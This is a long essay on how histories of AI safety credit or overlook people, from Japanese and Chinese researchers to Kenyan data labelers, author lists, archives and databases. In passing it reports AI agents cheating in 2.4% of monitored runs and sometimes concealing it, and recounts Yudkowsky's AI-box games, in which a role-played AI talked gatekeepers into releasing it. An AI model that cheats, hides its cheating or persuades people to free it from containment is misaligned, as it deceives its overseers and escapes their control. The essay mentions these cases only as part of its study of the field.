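Hiroshi Yamakawa joined Fujitsu's laboratories in 1992 and later served as chief editor for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. According to his profile on an English-language forum, he co-founded the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in 2015. The nonprofit promotes research on general-purpose AI modeled on the brain. In an English paper, *The whole brain architecture approach*, Yamakawa (2021) argued that engineers can combine computational mechanisms in too many ways to try them all, so they should narrow the search by copying the brain, the one general intelligence that already exists.

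The Initiative's place in a history of AI safety is debatable. *Understanding AGI* (2017), a Future of Life Institute interview with Yamakawa, gives the Initiative's vision as a world where "AI exists in harmony with humanity". But the Initiative also wanted to build the technology. WBAI's English text *The Future of AI* gives 2030 as the target for completing a human-like AI.

A strict historian could leave the Initiative out for that reason. But the same rule would exclude Google Brain and Vicarious, which also set out to build AI and whose foundings are listed on Timelines Wiki. It would also exclude the Singularity Institute, which began by trying to speed AI up. Language can't fully explain the omission either, since the Future of Life Institute had published its interview in English years before the chronology's last entries. The compilers either missed the Initiative or decided against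 including it.

Yamakawa is also a director of the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese nonprofit that Koichi Takahashi chairs. In slides for a conference talk, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) described Japanese researchers as having only a "minor presence" in alignment. He thought Japan had concentrated on immediate risks such as bias, privacy and copyright, and had paid relatively little attention to long-term ones. English-language histories are therefore unlikely to have omitted a large Japanese alignment field.

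English-language histories of AI safety have missed some of the field's beginnings. Takahashi listed academic meetings on AI and society from 2015 and draft government guidelines for AI research from 2017, which he had worked on as an expert. By mid-2024, his network had about 100 active members in its online workspace, many of them volunteers, and was about to launch what he called the first introductory alignment course in Japanese. BlueDot Impact had started in English about three years earlier.

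Dates can mislead historians as well. In his slides, Takahashi dates his paper on possible futures for machine intelligence to 2018, but the online copy he links to is from February 2023. A historian relying on the later date would take him for one of the many people who began writing about the subject after ChatGPT came out.

### Chinese readers of Bostrom

In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, scientists on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, published an article with colleagues about the dangers of human-level AI. They summarized possible approaches to alignment, drawing on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They admitted that China had paid relatively little attention to the subject and recommended studying foreign discussions of it.

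An analyst at Concordia AI, an organization that promotes safe AI with a focus on China, described the article in a reply to jskatt on the EA Forum question *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* The analyst said Huang had also endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on alignment. But many Chinese safety researchers worked on making models reliable or understanding how they function, and fewer worked on specifying the models' goals.

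Concordia had recently finished what the analyst called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China, and had translated a number of works from English to advertise it. The reply names all six speakers, among them Max Tegmark, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. Although a colleague wrote it, it credits the local people who organized the lectures and translated the texts only as an organization.

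On the same forum, *Working on global priorities and outreach in China* reports that a growing group of people with China-related careers had helped to support the Chinese editions of *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's future, but that passage doesn't name the translators either. Timelines Wiki mentions the Chinese *Alignment Newsletter* without naming a translator, although Xiaohu Zhu, who seems to have maintained it, wrote in the discussion that jskatt started about bringing it up to date.

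The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote a long essay in Chinese on the risks of AI, from unemployment and weapons to superintelligence, which he considered a threat to human existence. He wanted energy to be so plentiful that people and machines wouldn't compete for it. He also proposed a device that would destroy any AI that tried to rewrite its own program, and a new world politics based on the old Chinese idea of "all under heaven".

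Jeff Ding translated the essay for his newsletter. In *The Bostrom of China?*, he wrote that he had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, although he was then the China lead of FHI's governance program. When he asked a professor of political philosophy about Zhao, she said Zhao was very influential in China.

Zhao's essay was on record under his name, and no later account had dropped him, so his case fits none of the three ways of vanishing. Chinese readers could find him easily, but English readers depended on someone like Ding to translate him. Ding is also far more prominent in his newsletter than Turchin was in the Russian copy of Bostrom's paper, partly because Ding was publishing under his own name. As a result, an English-speaking historian is more likely to notice people who translate into English than people who translate out of it.

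### English forums and distant funders

In the LessWrong post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein gave a bleak view from inside China. Lao Mein looked through the Chinese forums on effective altruism and AI safety and found mostly expatriates and people living abroad, who usually posted in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. Only one group in China was doing technical alignment work. Its founder paid for everything personally and couldn't navigate the Western nonprofit funding system. Lao Mein guessed that the founder and China's effective altruists had each expected the other to get in touch if money was needed.

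One reader complained that the post contained almost no evidence and asked for links. The criticism was fair, and Lao Mein may have overlooked groups that didn't use those forums. Still, the story fits Coefficient Giving's habit of finding most recipients itself, which favors people its staff already know. The founder's case also shows how several obstacles can affect the same person, since Lao Mein names neither the founder nor the group. An English-speaking historian who wanted to include the founder would have only a few sentences to go on.

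Most of these people passed on ideas from Oxford and California, as a defender of founder-centered history could point out, although Zhao and Yamakawa also had their own. But this explains where the ideas began better than how they spread. Huang and Gao may have read *Superintelligence* in English and needed no translator. Concordia evidently thought that its Chinese audience did need one, and it had reason to know because it had organized a lecture series in China.

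Many of the people who worked in English appear by name in international documents. The first *Singapore Consensus*, from 2025, lists Yi Zeng, an AI researcher in Beijing, and Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia among its authors. Timelines Wiki omits Zeng and Concordia too, so working in English doesn't guarantee a place in an English history, but a historian who wanted to add them could start with the names in these documents.

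### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* credits people from more countries than most documents in the field. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second edition. In a summary of the report, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain that 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. The list includes China, Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia, but not the United States. It also includes Kenya and the Philippines, where companies employ many of the people who label data for AI.

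According to Bengio and colleagues, the panel of nominees "provided technical feedback only", and the writing team, led by the chair, had full discretion over the report's content.

| Role | People | Part in the text | Listed as authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair, Yoshua Bengio | 1 | Led the work and has ultimate responsibility | Yes |
| Writers | 33 | Wrote it | Yes |
| Senior advisers | 24 | Reviewed a draft | Yes |
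| Government and international nominees | 32 | Reviewed a draft | Yes |
| Advisers to the chair | 2 | Helped to plan it | Yes |
| Secretariat | 14 | Supported the project | No |

Kwan Yee Ng is the only one of the 33 writers listed with an organization focused on China, and none is listed with an institution in Africa, Latin America, India or Japan. However, affiliations don't show where people come from or which languages they read. The senior advisers are a little more spread out, with two at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one each at universities in Brazil and Chile.

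A full citation of the report lists 92 authors together. Zeng, who sat on the panel, appears alongside the people who drafted the chapters, so a reader who saw only the citation would think the writing was far more international than it was. The report's contributor pages are much clearer because they separate the roles.

A panelist who spots a serious mistake while reviewing may improve the report more than someone who drafts a routine page. But the writers decide which comments to use, and nobody outside the process can tell from the contributor list whether they took the advice of the panelist from Rwanda or Chile. Panelists are also supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's notice about the members of the *International AI Safety Report* panel. That work may well happen in other languages, and the report's list of authors won't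 record it.

### Whose safety the field considers

The 2026 edition also covers fewer subjects. The first edition, in 2025, dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, whereas the new one concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio explains in the foreword that the narrower scope followed extensive consultation and that the report would complement other work, including a new scientific panel at the United Nations. A few pages later, India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion.

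In November 2026 Silva, who is based in Belo Horizonte, and Oduro criticized the field's definition of safety much more sharply. They start from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all human beings. Silva and Oduro think the AI safety field does the same when it decides which harms count as catastrophes and which merely as bias.

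They tested this on the abstracts of the conference papers they had collected, after stating which results would contradict their claim. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. About 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of the 254 papers they found that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

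The researchers concede that part of this follows from their definitions. They usually classified work on social bias as ethics, so little of it could appear among the safety papers. To get around this, they recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately from its category. Because they read only abstracts, they would also miss a discussion of race in the body of a paper.

They also found that only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI, deceptive models, tests for dangerous abilities or biological threats. Most were about how models work, how to attack them and how to train them. This complicates the argument that safety researchers ignored race because they cared only about catastrophe, since one would then expect more papers on catastrophe. A preference for problems that researchers can study entirely on a computer would explain the neglect of both race and catastrophe,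 and nearly 94% of the safety papers did rely on automated measurements.

Prominent people in the field had defended its priorities before the paper appeared. Silva and Oduro quote Tegmark, who said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues "cease to even matter". They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who thought the possibility of machines replacing people was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, explains that the question "safety for whom?" can seem irrelevant to people with this view, because if all of humanity might die, the answer is everyone. Wang contrasts this with Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, who asked around the time of the Bletchley summit whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs doesn't face an existential threat of her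 own.

Tegmark's argument is a reasonable defense of working on extinction first, since Black people would die along with everyone else. Bengio's division of labor is also reasonable if others do the rest, and the number of ethics papers did nearly quadruple between 2020 and 2025. But neither reply addresses Silva and Oduro's best example. In several of the papers they found, researchers report that filters for toxic language, which are supposed to make AI safer, work badly for speakers of African American English. A safety measure that harms some of its users has a safety problem, however one ranks racism against extinction, yet the researchers presented it as a matter of ethics.

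All ten conferences in the study publish in English, so the study can't show whether researchers who write in Portuguese in Silva's country draw the same line between safety and racism.

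## What authorship lists, acknowledgments and citation counts leave out

Every paper that Silva and Oduro sorted lists its authors, and such lists are the most convenient record of who did AI safety research. Researchers also give credit by thanking people in acknowledgments, explaining in contributor statements who did what, and citing earlier work they relied on. An office manager or a program officer can easily go without any of these kinds of credit.

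### Who counts as an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has unusually explicit rules. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four conditions:

1. Contribute substantially to designing the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting the data.
2. Draft the text or review it critically.
3. Approve the final version.
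4. Agree to be accountable for the accuracy and integrity of the whole work.

People who only raised the money, gave general administrative support or edited the language belong in the acknowledgments, which should specify what they did. AI conferences and companies don't have to follow these rules.

Contributor statements give more detail. Many publishers use CRediT, a list of 14 roles that became an American national standard in 2022, according to NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*. The roles are conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation, methodology, project administration, resources, software, supervision, validation, visualization, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing.

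Some of these roles would suit people whom histories overlook. "Project administration" describes part of what Tanya Singh did at FHI, and "supervision" includes mentoring by people outside the core team, as MATS mentors do. But NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* explains that publishers use the list to describe what authors contributed, and that it isn't designed to determine who is an author. An administrator who isn't an author may therefore never be listed. "Funding acquisition" goes to whoever obtained a grant, which leaves out the program officer who argued for it.

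| Form of credit | Who usually gets it | Who usually doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | People who design, carry out and write up the research | Fundraisers, administrators, language editors |
| Acknowledgment | Anyone the authors choose to thank | People they forget or never met |
| Contributor statement | Authors, with their roles | Most people who aren't authors |
| Citation | Authors of earlier texts | People whose work wasn't a text |

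### How AI companies list contributors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model, to follow instructions. Contractors called labelers wrote sample answers and chose between the model's outputs, and researchers trained the model on their choices, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The acknowledgments list the labelers by name, "without whom this work would not have been possible". The list names 39 people, one of them twice, out of the roughly 40 labelers OpenAI had hired.

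The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists OpenAI's staff by task, including work that papers seldom mention, such as "training run babysitting", system administration, contracts and finance. David Farhi alone appears under "authorship & credit attribution", so he presumably recorded what everyone else had done. OpenAI also named 41 outside experts who tested the model for dangers, and noted that taking part didn't mean they endorsed its plans.

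Other employees got only a collective thank-you, which credited executive assistants and the recruiting, human resources and operations teams with hiring everyone and providing "an amazing office space". The acknowledgments don't mention labelers, although the staff list includes several people who managed "human data". The list, though careful, mistakenly includes two people twice among the employees who tried to make the model misbehave, so anyone counting contributors would have to check for duplicates.

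OpenAI kept the format for the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a later model, which lists seven people under "Legal" and has a heading for blog post authors. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has a long alphabetical list of contributors, in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, appears between Jitendra Harlalka and Anja Hauth, with nothing to show what any of them did. This avoids ranking people, but historians can learn much more from OpenAI's lists.

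*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) lists only Chen, Wen and Kirchner as authors, but 28 other researchers supplied ideas for the study. Each had up to eight hours, at $150 an hour, to devise a way of correcting a fault in an AI model, such as deception. Leaving them off the author list is reasonable because the study compared their ideas with those of AI agents, so they were closer to test subjects than to designers of the research.

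### The labelers in Kenya

Another group labeled text for OpenAI around the time of the InstructGPT project, and their names are not public. In a TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm, in November 2021. About three dozen workers in Kenya labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that detects such material, and later built the filter into ChatGPT.

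Sama disputed several of TIME's findings.

| Subject | TIME's findings | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; some workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |
| OpenAI's payment to Sama per hour | $12.50 | This covered all costs, including managers and infrastructure |

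The evidence on pay is fairly strong, because Perrigo had seen payslips and internal documents, while Sama wouldn't say which jobs paid close to $3.74. For comparison, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. The evidence of psychological harm is narrower. Perrigo interviewed four workers, who all said the work had mentally scarred them, but they may not have been typical of the three dozen workers.

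OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had contributed to the filter. It said that Sama was responsible for their pay and mental health care, that OpenAI had set no productivity targets, and that it had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty.

Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories under a separate project, a request OpenAI called a miscommunication. Four employees said their managers had also blamed an earlier TIME investigation into Sama's work for Facebook. Most labelers moved to other work without their monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and some lost their jobs. One labeler recalled telling Sama that the work had been a way to provide for their families.

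OpenAI had thanked the InstructGPT labelers by name, most of whom lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Naming these workers may not have been appropriate, because the four who spoke to Perrigo asked for anonymity out of fear for their livelihoods, and ICMJE advises journals to get written permission from everyone whom authors acknowledge. OpenAI could still have thanked the workers as a group and described their task. But it doesn't disclose which outsourcing firms it uses, so without the investigation the public might not have known that these labelers existed.

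Acknowledgments also leave out pay and working conditions. The InstructGPT acknowledgments name the labelers but omit their wages. TIME's article reports the Kenyan workers' wages without naming them.

### Whether labeling belongs in the history

There is a good case for including the InstructGPT labelers in a history of AI safety. OpenAI's researchers presented the project as alignment research, cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and described RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning machines more capable than people.

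The labelers' judgment mattered too. They agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and to save money the researchers usually had one person label each comparison. Different labelers would have produced somewhat different training data, which weakens the objection that anyone could have done the job. The researchers also shaped the results by writing the instructions and answering questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The Kenyan labelers may have had less help. When one of them asked OpenAI how to label a story in which consent was ambiguous, the document Perrigo saw contained no reply.

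The case for including the Kenyan workers is less clear. In a footnote, OpenAI's researchers distinguished alignment research from the common practice of training a model on human data to perform well for a company's particular purpose. The filter could count as commercial work of that kind, since GPT-3 had been hard to sell partly because it produced violent, sexist and racist remarks. The filter also had little to do with the loss of human control.

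However, the filter was meant to prevent harm, and OpenAI described the labeling as part of its work on safe AI. InstructGPT was also commercial, and much of its training data began as requests from OpenAI's customers. The workers' motives don't settle the question either. Most presumably took the job for the wages, but so did many operations staff at AI safety organizations.

Some people in AI safety also doubt that RLHF reduced the danger, because it helped companies turn language models into popular products. That is a reason to judge its effects carefully, but the doubt applies to the researchers' work as much as to the labelers'. A historian should include both the people who labeled examples for ChatGPT's filter and the OpenAI employees who designed it if the filter counts as safety work, and leave out both if it counts as ordinary product development.

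### Why citations undercount the field

Citation counts miss much of the work in AI safety because it never appeared in a journal or at a conference. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, explains why. Some researchers post their findings first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where they get quick and detailed replies. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considered a very long time in AI. People who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers.

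David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

Transformer reported that DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish in about 2022. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering, and said that this discouraged people from starting some projects. If this single account is right, some safety research has left no public text to cite. Citation databases can also miss research published on company websites.

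Many influential documents were never public, such as program officers' internal arguments for grants and Ryan Kidd's suggestions for improving MATS. Either kind could affect more careers than a well-cited paper.

Academics lose citations too. Researchers who study language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. Krueger, meanwhile, has warned that some established academics think people on LessWrong are confident about things they know little about. Academics who think this might be reluctant to cite even a useful forum post.

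Better counting wouldn't necessarily favor overlooked contributors over founders. Yudkowsky published much of his most influential writing on blogs and as Harry Potter fan fiction, so citation counts probably understate his influence more than that of Bostrom, who wrote academic papers and a well-known book. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writing helped them decide to join the field. Counting every forum post would still leave out the people who kept the forums running.

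A lack of citations doesn't prove neglect either. Many posts get little attention because they aren't very good, and Transformer's main complaint is that outsiders scrutinize AI safety ideas too little.

### A network of conference authors

Researchers who study authorship must also decide which papers to collect. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, three of them devoted to safety or ethics. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

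They then linked people who had written papers together, and found that 83.1% of collaborations between safety and ethics researchers were within the same group. Of the pairs with one researcher from each group, 16.9% were connected by a chain of five or fewer collaborations, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. This is decent evidence of a divide, though not of a complete separation.

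The study describes 83.1% of collaborations as being between people who work on only one subject. That is hard to reconcile with its own scoring, which shows that 51% of authors in the network had written on both subjects, unless the calculation leaves out many collaborations involving these mixed authors.

The study's most striking claim, that just 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, is weaker. Roytburg and Miller make it in the abstract and repeat it in the conference proceedings version, but their results are for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, the figure was still 86.4%. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of the concentration comes from a few very well-connected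 authors who would link almost any two groups in the network.

The study is of limited use for deciding who built AI safety. It leaves out journals, company reports, preprints and everything before 2020, when the Singularity Institute's successor was already 20 years old. Roytburg and Miller had sensible reasons for some of these exclusions. Preprints, for example, haven't passed peer review, and including them could count the same work twice. But a researcher who published only on LessWrong would not appear in the data.

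To make their network dense enough to analyze, Roytburg and Miller dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564 of the 20,690 authors. This removed 87% of the people who had written only on safety, leaving 1,233 of 9,634. Many of those removed were probably newcomers, including the kind of people that training programs recruit.

Coauthorship networks also leave out organizers. If two researchers met at a retreat and later wrote a paper together, the network would show the link between them but not the person who invited them both.

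### Credit for AI systems

AI systems now do work that would earn a person credit. In 2023 OpenAI noted that it had used GPT-4 to help with the wording of the GPT-4 technical report. In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents at Anthropic searched the literature, proposed training methods, ran the experiments and wrote a short paper describing each method. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven problems where people had proposed ideas, although the people could not revise theirs after seeing results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run. The human researchers cost $150 an hour, and TIME found that the Kenyan labelers took home about $2 an hour or less.

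The study lists three authors, all human, which fits ICMJE's rule that chatbots can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper. Responsibility mattered in practice here because Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs they monitored, and in some cases the agents had concealed it.

*Quick clarification on authorship* reports that several mathematicians declined to sign the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for people, because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes be credited as its author.

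OpenAI has tried a third approach, signing a mathematics paper with only the company's name. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected when a blogger named the employees who had prompted the AI and checked its proof, arguing that the whole company had contributed. He may be right, and his argument resembles the one for collective history. But historians can learn even less about who did the work from a company name than from an ordinary list of authors.

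## What archives keep and what collective histories build from them

Historians who want to credit more people in AI safety can only use the records that somebody saved. Much of the early evidence survives because people argued on public mailing lists and blogs, and because the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, copied their web pages. These sources favor people who wrote in public over those who mostly made phone calls or booked rooms, who may have left almost no record.

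A set of role-playing games illustrates the imbalance. In 2002 Yudkowsky began to play an AI locked inside a computer, while another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. Timelines Wiki has a separate entry for each of the first three games, which preserves the names of the gatekeepers, Nathan Russell, David McFadzean and Carl Shulman. All three released the AI. The players kept their conversations private, so outsiders still don't know how Yudkowsky persuaded them. Christian Rovner also became the Singularity Institute's volunteer coordinator in 2002. That job must have taken more time than a single game, but the wiki's timeline of the field has no entry for it.

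Recent sources have a similar bias. Arb Research's yearly reviews of technical safety research draw on papers and blog posts but leave out tweets, chat servers, code repositories and the Google documents that researchers share privately. The reviewers try to include early, unfinished work but concede that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". The events database published in July 2026 took its research milestones for 2024 and 2025 from these reviews, so it probably lacks whatever Arb missed.

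Occasionally, records preserve the name of someone who supported an event but not the event itself, the reverse of what historians usually find. Princeton CITP, the university's center for technology policy, announced that it would not record a talk by Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community. The same announcement names Jean Butcher as the contact for disability access.

### Websites, secrets and contracts

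The Future of Humanity Institute could not update its website after 2022, and in April 2024 a new site with a closing statement replaced it. Historians can still consult saved copies of the old site, but those from between 2022 and 2024 may be misleading. For example, Tanya Singh left in June 2022, but a staff page saved later might still list her and omit the part-time administrator who took over some of her work.

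Organizations also change their names, which makes their staff harder to trace. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Someone who searches only for the current names will miss people who worked there earlier.

At MIRI, the gap was deliberate. According to Timelines Wiki, MIRI announced near the end of 2018 that it would keep its research private by default, because it worried that some results could help other people build dangerous AI sooner. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it hurt some staff more than others. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were already well known, but a programmer who joined in 2019 could spend years on a secret project and leave with no public work. A historian who counted papers might conclude that the programmer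 had done no research. Open Philanthropy's 2019 and 2020 grants, together worth more than $10 million, both came after the announcement.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure for work that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish in full. In a pilot study, Navaie also scored ten published alignment papers and found that only one met the standard for transparency and none cited an independent check of its main claim. With one scorer and ten papers, the true share of transparent papers could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Navaie's aim is better evidence for safety claims, but graded disclosure could also help historians, because an institute could keep its findings secret and still publish a list of who had worked there and in what role.

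Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them to criticize the company or mention that the agreements existed. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after the news site Vox reported them. Historians should therefore be careful with interviews that former employees gave before then. Someone who praised the company's safety work may have given their full opinion or left out their criticisms. Such an omission is harder to notice than a missing web page, because a favorable interview looks complete.

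### What Timelines Wiki's rules let in

Unlike most histories of AI safety, Timelines Wiki publishes its rules for what to include. Its compilers try to list the launch of every AI safety organization and most of Open Philanthropy's grants in the area. For the years since 2000, they also include commentary that was fairly notable or changed the conversation in a particular community. The rules don't cover appointments, training or the running of events.

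From January 2000 to October 2008, the timeline has 16 entries: nine publications, three of Yudkowsky's games with gatekeepers, the foundings of the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, a symposium on machine ethics, and the start of the blog Overcoming Bias. It omits Tyler Emerson, who ran the Singularity Institute for more than half of this period, and the first Singularity Summits, which the institute held during these years.

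The same wiki's chronology of MIRI records the appointments of both Emerson and Rovner, so indifference can't explain the omission. Compilers can include that much detail for one institute but not for a whole field. When they shorten the story, they keep whatever has a date, a title and a public page, as an organization's launch usually does, and leave out work like ten years of competent bookkeeping, which has none of these.

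The rule on grants covers most grants from Open Philanthropy, which published them, but has no equivalent for other donors. A group that depended on small private gifts is therefore less likely to get an entry than one that Open Philanthropy supported, even if the two did equally useful work.

Still, readers can check compilers' written rules. A critic who thinks the wiki neglects organizers can propose a rule for including them, whereas a two-sentence background paragraph includes Bostrom without explanation.

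### What the July 2026 database counts

The July 2026 database began as a test of the usual story, in which a few philosophers raised the alarm and researchers followed. Its author thought this story was too tidy. The database is a table of 323 events and 129 actors, including funders, governments and training programs as well as thinkers. Each row has a source and the author's level of confidence in it.

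The database lists only five events from 2005 to 2012, the foundings of the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, DeepMind, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality. It lists 82 from 2024 to mid-2026, not counting grants. The author warns that such totals measure how much the project collected rather than how much happened, and that the project searched recent years far more thoroughly.

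This warning applies to the percentages too. Philosophy and strategy fall from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, which the author interprets as a shift from philosophy to experiments. The field did shift that way, but the 67% represents only six of nine events. If the author had added the seven Singularity Summits and a few staff appointments, organizing might have looked like the main activity of the earlier period.

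The database also dates MIRI's founding to 2005, five years late, on the grounds that the institute turned to the risks of AI that year. Wikipedia's rewritten article also puts this change of purpose in 2005, apparently by mistake, so the date may have spread from there. According to Timelines Wiki, the official purpose on the institute's tax forms was to create a friendly, self-improving AI until 2006, and it changed in 2007. A history that starts the institute in 2005 leaves out the first volunteers and the role of Brian and Sabine Atkins as founders.

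Small organizations can also go unrecorded when they close. The database records three closures: the FTX Future Fund, the Future of Humanity Institute and a safety team at OpenAI. It omits AI Safety Support, which closed in 2023.

Few of the 129 actors are people. The author's main chart has about 115 organizations, so at most about 14 actors, or 11%, are individuals. The real number may be lower, since in describing the database the author treats only the researcher Paul Christiano and the donors Jaan Tallinn and Craig Newmark as actors in their own right. Shifting a history's focus away from founders therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone else gets credit, because the staff are as absent from an entry for "MATS" or "Open Philanthropy" as from an entry for Bostrom.

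Grant recipients appear only in free-text notes, so the charts show which subjects, such as interpretability, each funder supported, but not which groups spent the money.

### A study that starts from the money

Ahmed and four colleagues treated AI safety as a culture instead of a series of events. They began in spring 2022 by identifying which AI safety research, fellowships, institutions and community projects were getting money, then described what that money had produced (Ahmed, 2023, *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*). In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said they had started with the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business.

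They found four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and competitions with prize pools of up to $1 million. The activities reinforce one another. Someone who has read *Superintelligence* finds a forum where people discuss it, and then a career service that directs them to jobs. Organizers increasingly attached the competitions to academic computer science conferences, which helped bring the subject into universities.

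Ahmed noticed that more and more newcomers had no ties to effective altruism or to the study of human extinction, but still had to pass through institutions that people with those interests had shaped. This explains how a few people's ideas kept reaching strangers who had never met them and might not have read them, which a founder-centered history can't easily explain.

The full study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, came out in April 2024 in a special issue of the journal First Monday on ideology and power in AI. dblp, an index of computer science publications, lists its authors as Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the issue's editors, who argue that "shaping discourse about the AI industry is itself a form of power". A collective history can be critical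 of the community it describes. Ahmed wanted to know how a small community had gained so much influence, and thought it should be more accountable for the results.

Yet the individuals it singles out are mostly familiar. In the 2023 summary, the only people Ahmed names from the field are Bostrom, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sam Bowman, a professor who had joined Anthropic. The full study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and eventually builds language models at a technology company. The opening doesn't mention who runs the group. Some restraint is reasonable, since scholars who criticize a community should hesitate to single out its 20-year-old volunteers.

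Because the study starts with grants, it will also miss much of the unpaid work in AI safety. Ahmed told Overthink that "a lot of voluntary labor" goes into the field, including research that people post on forums. AI Safety Camp's organizers, for instance, would be easier to find in the years when they had funding than when they worked unpaid.

Ahmed's 2023 summary puts more weight on texts and funded projects than on watching people work, which may be why it gets one important belief wrong. It places the danger discussed at the Bletchley Park summit hundreds of years in the future, but many people in the field expected it within decades or sooner. The same researchers were also doing a second study, in which they asked people who worked on alignment what they did every day. Interviews like these are better suited to correcting such mistakes.

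### One conference told twice

Nearly every history of AI safety mentions the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, so it is a good test of what naming more people can explain.

The short version of the story centers on the famous guests. Six months after *Superintelligence* came out, Max Tegmark invited Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and other AI researchers to a conference on an island. The guests discussed the dangers of AI, many of them signed an open letter, and Musk gave $10 million. Soares later called the conference a turning point.

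A fuller version starts earlier, ends later and involves many more people.

| Contribution | People and organizations |
|---|---|
| Summits that may have drawn Tegmark to the subject | Tyler Emerson, Amy Willey Labenz and their colleagues |
| Founding the Future of Life Institute in 2014 | Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark |
| Local organizing | Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark, Krakovna, János Kramár, Richard Mallah, Tegmark and Susan Young |
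| Money and support for the conference | Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
| The list of research problems that accompanied the letter | Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark, with help from Kramár and Mallah |
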